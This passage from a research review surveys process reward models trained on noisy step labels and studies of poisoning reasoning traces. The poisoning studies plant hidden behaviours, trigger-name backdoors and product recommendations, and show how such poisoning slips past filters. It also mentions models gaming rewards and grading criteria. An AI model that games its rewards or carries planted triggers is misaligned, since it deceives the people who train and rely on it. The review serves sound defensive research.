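The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, despite having the least training data, but it chose slightly fewer right answers than the PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' own Monte Carlo labels. None of the four PRMs beat a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. Picking a right answer whenever the eight included one would have scored 74.7%.

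Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. A strict grader correctly gives these solutions lower scores, but that reduces accuracy when only the final answer counts. On 259 such solutions from the hardest olympiad set, the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels located the error in 1.2%, and the one trained on human labels located it in 28.2%. Missing these errors does not hurt the *Math-Shepherd* PRM in best-of-N selection.

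The choice of test may also hide some of the harm. All eight candidates answer the same question, so if Monte Carlo labelling makes a grader too harsh on hard questions, it probably marks all eight down and leaves their order much the same. ProcessBench applies one cut-off to every question, so it exposes this harshness. On its OlympiadBench problems, the PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' own Monte Carlo labels recognised only 41.3% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 97.1% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels.

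Multiplying the scores penalizes PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, because each of their scores estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. If that chance is 0.7 after each of five steps, the product is 0.17, though the solution still has a 0.7 chance of being right. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked better for these PRMs, while the product or the lowest score worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. When only the last score is used, the PRM is mostly grading the answer. Four publicly released PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions.

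### Cleaning the labels

Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only the solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and a 72-billion-parameter judge agreed on the first error. This kept about 40% of their 860,000 solutions, and a PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all 860,000 with the judge's labels. When they filtered a larger set of 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million, the resulting PRM had an F1 of 73.5 and chose right answers 67.6% of the time, 1.4 points more than majority voting.

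This remedy assumes that the completer and the judge rarely make the same mistake. That's plausible for lucky recoveries, because the judge reads the step itself, but less so for errors so natural that both models accept them. The filter may also discard hard solutions more often than easy ones, since labels tend to differ on hard ones.

#### Discounting attempts that repair the step

Xie and colleagues used a small judge model to filter out lucky recoveries. The judge reads each successful attempt, and any attempt that explicitly corrects the step under examination is counted as a failure. In the prime-factor example, the attempt that found 481 = 13 × 37 would no longer count in favour of the third step. With one completer, the small judge raised agreement with human labels from 61.0% to 68.2%, and a larger judge raised it to 71.0%.

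They then trained a PRM on the corrected labels. Wherever its score differed from a label by more than a set threshold, they replaced the label with the score, then started training again. They did this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. All three PRMs in the table were trained on 128,000 solutions. The last two columns show the percentage of correct answers when the PRM chose among eight solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model and from a 3-billion-parameter model.

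| Method | ProcessBench F1 | 14B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM, raw Monte Carlo labels | 30.4 | 71.5 | 60.4 |
| PRM, repairs discounted | 44.3 | 74.7 | 63.2 |
| PRM, repairs discounted and labels revised | 57.4 | 75.9 | 65.4 |
| No PRM, one answer | – | 72.7 | 59.8 |
| No PRM, majority vote of eight | – | 75.8 | 66.3 |

This is much stronger evidence of harm to final answers than the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. With the 14-billion-parameter model, choosing among eight solutions with the noisiest PRM gave worse results than writing a single answer without a grader. Cleaning the labels added 4.4 points, but even the best PRM only matched the majority vote, which needs no labels.

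The two studies used different amounts of data (128,000 and 860,000 solutions), and random errors do less damage in a larger set. Xie and colleagues averaged the step scores, while Zhang and colleagues multiplied them. Either difference could explain why raw Monte Carlo labels did so badly in one study and not in the other.

Letting the PRM revise its labels assumes that when the two strongly disagree, the label is more likely to be wrong than the PRM. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that little noise remains after the first correction, but by their own measurements, about three in ten labels still disagreed with human labels. Revision can work at that rate if the mistakes are scattered, but not if the completer makes the same mistake on every similar step, because the PRM then learns that mistake too.

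#### Correcting for what the completer can do

Ding and colleagues cleaned Monte Carlo labels without a judge. They measured how often the completer solved each question from scratch, which they call its self-confidence, and did most of their labelling on questions where this was high. When a solution to one of these questions reached the right answer, they added it to the training set with every step marked correct. They labelled steps individually only in solutions with wrong answers, which saves a great deal of computing because labelling a ten-step solution takes 80 attempts.

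Ding and colleagues then divided a step's success rate by the self-confidence and capped the result at 1. If a strong model solves the question 80% of the time from scratch and 50% of the time after a certain step, the label is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. A weaker model with rates of 40% and 25% gives the same label. They used these fractional labels only within two steps of the first reported error, where most mistakes about its position occur, and kept 0s and 1s elsewhere.

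With 101,000 samples labelled by a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, Ding and colleagues' PRM reached an F1 of 56.8, about the same as a PRM trained on human labels (56.5). With 197,000 samples from three models, it reached 59.1. In best-of-8 selection it then chose right answers 70.1% of the time, compared with 69.3% for human labels and 68.7% for majority voting. The underlying model scored 19.9 when asked to find the error before any PRM training, so the improvement that Ding and colleagues emphasise, from 19.9 to 59.1, isn't the effect of cleaning.

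The method assumes that a model that usually solves a question also labels its steps reliably. This holds for correct steps, but such a model can also repair wrong steps and so may label them correct. The method also assumes that correct answers to easy questions come from correct steps, which is mostly true of grade-school problems.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gain from this method. Applying the cleaning procedure to *Math-Shepherd*'s solutions, with a different completer, raised F1 only from 27.8 to 29.1 for one 7-billion-parameter PRM and from 21.8 to 25.9 for a smaller one. The original result may therefore be due more to the choice of questions and completer than to the arithmetic on the labels.

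#### Choosing a tenth of the data

The dataset in the study by Li and colleagues has 565,000 solutions to problems with images, and Monte Carlo labels from 16 attempts per step. A step with one success in 16 gets the same positive label as a step with 16, though it is far more likely to be a lucky recovery. Li and colleagues ranked the solutions by

(p(1 − p) + 0.05) × R

where p is the share of steps with a positive label and R is the average success rate of those steps. A six-step solution with four positive steps that average 70% scores 0.19. One with six positive steps that average 95% scores 0.05, because it contains no errors to learn from.

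Training on the top 10% of the data gave an F1 of 65.5 on a human-labelled benchmark, compared with 65.1 for the full dataset and 62.9 for a random 10%. With a different base model, it took the top 25% to match the full dataset. When choosing the best of 16 candidate answers, the PRM trained on the top 25% scored 0.7 to 2 points higher on four benchmarks than the one trained on the full dataset.

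The PRM trained on the full, uncleaned dataset had already raised the underlying model's accuracy by 3.4 to 5.9 points on the same benchmarks. These gains are small by comparison, so the selection mainly saved computation. It treats a low success rate as a sign that a positive label is unreliable, but correct steps on hard problems can also have low success rates, and the selection tends to drop them along with the unreliable labels.

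#### Discarding the step labels

Jia and colleagues trained a PRM without any step labels, using only whether each solution's final answer was right. Their PRM estimates the probability p_t that the solution has gone wrong by step t. To compare these estimates with the label for the whole solution, they take a weighted average in which the weight of step t is proportional to e^(p_t/α). With α = 0.2 and estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the third step gets 96% of the weight and the average is 0.87. The average is therefore close to the estimate for the worst step, and the PRM has to learn during training which step that is.

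On *Math-Shepherd*'s solutions, this gave an F1 of 40.2, compared with 27.8 for a PRM trained on the Monte Carlo labels of the same solutions, so discarding the step labels made the PRM better at judging steps. The effect on final answers was smaller. When the PRMs chose among 64 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, the one trained without step labels picked a correct answer 67.8% of the time, and the one trained on Monte Carlo labels did so 65.4% of the time. A majority vote was right 63.2% of the time, and a single answer 44.6%. Even a PRM that is poor at finding errors can therefore help a model that often gets the answer wrong.

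The method assumes that a solution with a right answer contains no wrong steps, but the experts who labelled ProcessBench found wrong steps in up to half of such solutions to olympiad problems. Jia and colleagues tested how much this matters in a controlled experiment. They took 30,000 solutions with human labels, half of them flawed, and replaced some of the correct ones with flawed solutions labelled as correct.

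| Correct solutions replaced | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench F1 | 64.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 62.0 |

The drop at 20% is only 2.4 points, and the scores don't fall steadily in between, so part of it may be chance. But 20% noise is milder than it sounds, because it mislabels only 3,000 of 18,000 flawed solutions. That is one in six, well below the one half at which one-sided errors would make a 0.5 cut-off fail. The test also adds noise to the labels of whole solutions, so it doesn't measure how well a PRM works when 20% of its step labels are wrong in one direction.

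### Training a model on the scores

A noisy PRM may be more dangerous when it supplies training rewards than when it scores finished solutions. Suppose a model writes a kind of empty but confident step in 1% of its solutions, and the PRM always gives that step the highest score. In best-of-8 selection, about 8% of questions will have at least one such solution among the eight candidates. In reinforcement learning, each high score makes the step more frequent, so the PRM's rare mistake can become common. The same thing happened with answer rewards that a model could learn to trigger.

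Adding up step scores makes this worse. Ten mediocre steps scoring 0.6 each total 6, while five good steps scoring 0.95 each total 4.75. A model trained on the sum can therefore gain by padding its solutions with harmless steps. Scoring each solution by its lowest step removes this incentive, and Jia and colleagues cite work in which it greatly reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. They still describe training on PRM scores as an open problem because of reward hacking.

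Direct measurements of how label errors affect a trained model are much scarcer than grading results. Xie and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to try reinforcement learning, and the other label-cleaning studies described here also tested their PRMs on error-finding and selection. *PRO-Step* comes closer to a direct measurement because it uses step rewards to pair preferred steps with rejected ones, then trains the question-answering model on those pairs. Removing a filter that kept only pairs with a clear difference in outcome gave 2.5 times as many pairs and about the same average performance. Either the weaker pairs were mostly sound, or the extra data made up for their errors.

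Reinforcement learning with a grader of reasoning has worked at least once, in the experiment described earlier, where penalising right answers with flawed reasoning eventually raised accuracy. But that experiment didn't vary how many of the grader's training labels were wrong. Best-of-N results are a poor substitute for such a test, because the solutions come from a model that wasn't trained against the PRM and so couldn't have learned to exploit its errors.

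## Deliberate tampering with training traces

An attacker chooses which examples to corrupt, which steps to change, and where the false steps lead, whereas random errors can fall anywhere. The theory of malicious noise and the parity proof both show how much more harm well-placed errors can do than scattered ones, partly because an attacker can avoid flips that cancel each other out. An attacker can also keep every final answer correct, so that a filter on final answers removes none of the corrupted examples.

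Some tampering is meant to make a model worse at the whole task, and the damage shows up in its test scores. Targeted tampering changes the model's behaviour only on inputs the attacker has chosen, so the model can still do well on every ordinary benchmark.

### Correct answers, useless traces

Some of the clearest evidence of general degradation comes from attempts to stop others from training on a model's outputs, which a company that sells access to the model may not want. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite another's traces to make them bad training material while keeping them coherent and their answers correct. They then trained three student models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on the rewritten traces. With the most effective rewriting, the students scored below 20% on both GSM8K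 and MATH, up to 61.3 points less than after training on the original traces.

The rewritten traces reached the right answer more often than the originals, because the rewriting model corrected some mistakes. A developer who compared the two datasets by their final answers would pick the rewritten one, even though it is harmful. In Misra and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, wrong traces with right answers were the mildest kind of corruption, but those errors weren't optimised to do harm.

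Tests like this may overstate the damage, because the student usually gives every trace equal weight. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) let the student give more weight to traces that reduced its loss on a separate set of examples. Against leading protection methods, this raised the student's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH by roughly 50% compared with ordinary training. Some of the traces that received little weight were mostly one word repeated. When Ma and colleagues gave more weight to the informative steps within their rewritten traces, the students did even worse. Reweighting probably helps only if some good traces remain and the developer has reliable examples to judge them by.

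### Diverted traces, mostly unchanged answers

Targeted tampering with traces alone can be ineffective. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on s1K, a set of 1,000 questions with long traces, plus some altered examples. Each altered example had a normal question and a correct answer, but its trace drifted into solving a different problem. For a question about the last three digits of a factorial, for instance, the trace might work out a product of Fibonacci numbers. The team then tested the model on 400 questions of the affected kinds.

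| Altered examples | Contamination share | Traces that ended on another problem | Answers to another problem | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 73.0% |
| 60 | 5.7% | 10.3% | 3.3% | 67.0% |
| 120 | 10.7% | 30.8% | 4.5% | 66.0% |
| 210 | 17.4% | 63.8% | 14.0% | 68.0% |

The last column makes the model look more robust than it is. For every number 15 or above, the factorial and the Fibonacci product both end in 000, so a model that solves the wrong problem still gets the right digits. The share of answers that address a different problem is a better measure, and it also stayed far below the share of diverted traces. On two sets of programming problems with 210 altered examples, 36% to 41% of traces were diverted, but only 8% to 9% of answers were.

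Foerster and colleagues attribute this partly to self-correction, but the model explicitly debated the mismatch in only 17 of 680 traces. Far more often, it finished the trace on the wrong problem and then answered the original question, which they call an emergent form of robustness. A simpler possible reason, which they also acknowledge, is that every altered example rewarded the model for giving the right answer after a diverted trace. When they also altered the answers for one type of problem, the rate of diverted answers was 84% for that type and stayed at about 14% for the others. Keeping the answers correct hides the tampering from a filter but also trains the model to ignore the tampering.

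Ordinary benchmarks would hardly have revealed the problem. The model trained on data with 210 altered examples scored 89.8% on a mathematics test, compared with 89.0% after clean training. On AIME 2024, it solved only three fewer of the 30 problems.

### Ten altered traces in a thousand

Altered traces had a much larger effect on questions that the training data didn't cover. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (*Thought-Transfer*, 2026) changed 10 of the 1,000 traces in s1K, again leaving the questions and correct answers alone, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the result. For a test with code, they changed 200 of 20,000 traces. The table shows how often the planted behaviour appeared in answers to 100 new questions on the target topic.

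| Altered traces | Planted behaviour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Recommending an invented chemistry textbook | 79% |
| Chemistry | Misstating what makes a molecule aromatic | 43% |
| Chemistry | Recommending a particular VPN (a privacy service) | 69% |
| Chemistry | Overstating how anonymous a VPN makes its users | 22% |
| Programming | Importing an unverified library when collecting data from websites | 98% |

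The textbook and the chemistry error never appeared in answers on other topics. In the VPN tests, the altered traces were unrelated to privacy, so an attacker doesn't need to tamper with examples of the task they want to affect.

These results are compatible with those of Foerster and colleagues. Their model had seen correct answers to the problems under attack, whereas nothing in this training data taught the model to drop the planted idea before answering. Recommending a book also needn't conflict with anything the model learned in pretraining. The two false claims spread less widely, probably because they conflicted with correct information from pretraining. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. The success rate of the false claims fell by 12% as the reasoning limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but the error returned at 4,096 and above.

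The model that recommended the VPN also improved on MATH-500, from 78.0% before fine-tuning to 88.2% after. Chaudhari and colleagues warn that such gains encourage developers to adopt a poisoned dataset. A developer would see only the higher score, and the improvement presumably comes from the 990 unaltered traces.

### Checking and cleaning the data

Using a model to filter out faulty reasoning removes too many good traces, because unaltered traces also contain false starts and detours. When Foerster and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to flag logical inconsistencies, it flagged 63.8% of the altered examples in one programming set, but also 43.9% of the unaltered ones. A filter with these rates would reduce a set of 1,000 unaltered and 210 altered examples to 561 unaltered and 76 altered, lowering the altered share only from 17.4% to 11.9%.

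Chaudhari and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the consistency of traces. At a threshold that rejected 14% of clean traces, this filter caught 18% of the altered traces in which the planted material blended in best. In a dataset with 10 such traces in 1,000, it would remove about 139 good traces and only about two bad ones. Filtering out improbable text worked even less well. A process reward model might not help either, since a trace can contain a planted book recommendation even when every step is correct.

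Altered training data may be hard to detect, even for someone who knows exactly how it was altered. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied short answers to everyday instructions, not reasoning traces. Training on these answers secretly made a model favour a person, country or religion. The researchers told GPT-5.1-mini the method and the target, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the altered examples. None of the 11 defences they tried on the data worked consistently.

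Having another model paraphrase every answer gave mixed results. When asked for a favourite, GPT-4.1 Mini named Ronald Reagan 78% of the time after training on altered data with a random tenth removed, and 24% of the time after training on the paraphrased version. But for the United Kingdom the rate rose from 36% to 52%. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from paraphrasing as marginal, though the drop for Reagan was large. Paraphrasing also failed to counter the rewritten traces of Ma and colleagues, and lowered the students' accuracy further.

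Three more passes over clean examples only reduced the success rate of the planted textbook recommendation from 81% to 80%. Training a smaller model on 10,000 pairs of good and bad mathematical reasoning reduced the rate from 60% to 51%, but also lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 63.8% to 51.2%. Reinforcement learning repaired the models of Misra and colleagues because wrong steps lowered their reward, but a reward for correct mathematics does not penalize recommending a book.

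### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data doesn't always weaken a poisoning attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest models saw over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. By contrast, Draganov and colleagues found that the share of altered examples mattered, with 2,000 out of 5,000 working as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Adding clean examples should therefore weaken their attack.

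Diluting tampered data with ordinary data sometimes strengthens its effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model under instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the user in every prompt was called Michael. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

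The extra training wasn't the cause, since training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. Clean data had a similar effect in three other settings, including one with harmful behaviour. In that setting, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under a prompt that invited it to. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples replaced 80% of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7%.

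Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples help the model work out what the unusual behaviour goes with. In the poisoned data, number lists and the name Michael always appear together, so the model could link German to either one. It tends to link it to the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. Clean number lists without German rule out the task and leave the name. In their simple regression model, the share of the behaviour that appears in response to the trigger is

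L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%.

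The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. The model produced no German when the team replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, or when they removed the names from all the prompts before training. Before mixing datasets, developers could therefore try to remove any features that identify where examples came from, but Clarke and colleagues haven't tested this as a defence.

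The experiments used small language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and none corrupted the steps of a worked solution. We therefore don't know how often clean traces would strengthen the effect of altered ones. But the results undermine the precaution of training a test model on a suspect dataset by itself and accepting the data if nothing bad happens.

### Guarantees from a majority vote

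Some defences come with a proof. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, build on a method that splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and outputs whatever most of the models choose. A corrupted example can affect only the model trained on its part. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, then k corrupted examples can't change the result as long as

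V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

If 20 models vote 15 to 5, no set of four corrupted examples can change the result.

Ghitu and Wicker extend this to attacks that aim for a particular harmful output. They trained 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, each on 100 examples, and had the copies vote on which software tool to call. For the median test question, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 of the 50,000 examples, or 0.5%, to get a different valid tool call. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But voting took 150 seconds per answer on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

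The guarantees weaken quickly for longer text. In tests with 20 models trained on human preferences, the basic method could guarantee that about the first six tokens would stay the same if one example was corrupted. With nine corrupted examples, the guarantee covered half a token or less on average. A reasoning trace can have thousands of tokens. A developer could instead have the models write their own traces and vote only on the final answers, since the vote-counting rule doesn't depend on how a model reaches its choice. But to withstand the 210 altered examples in the largest test by Foerster and colleagues, the vote would need at least 421 models, each trained on fewer than three examples.

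Voting can also help when it offers no guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker ran a known attack that altered 10% of the preference data, enough to contaminate the training data of all 20 models. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, and voting reduced this to 5.7%. One possible reason is that splitting the data gives each model only a twentieth as many altered examples, although their share of its data stays about the same. This would matter if the attack, like the one with 250 documents, depends on the number of altered examples rather than their share.
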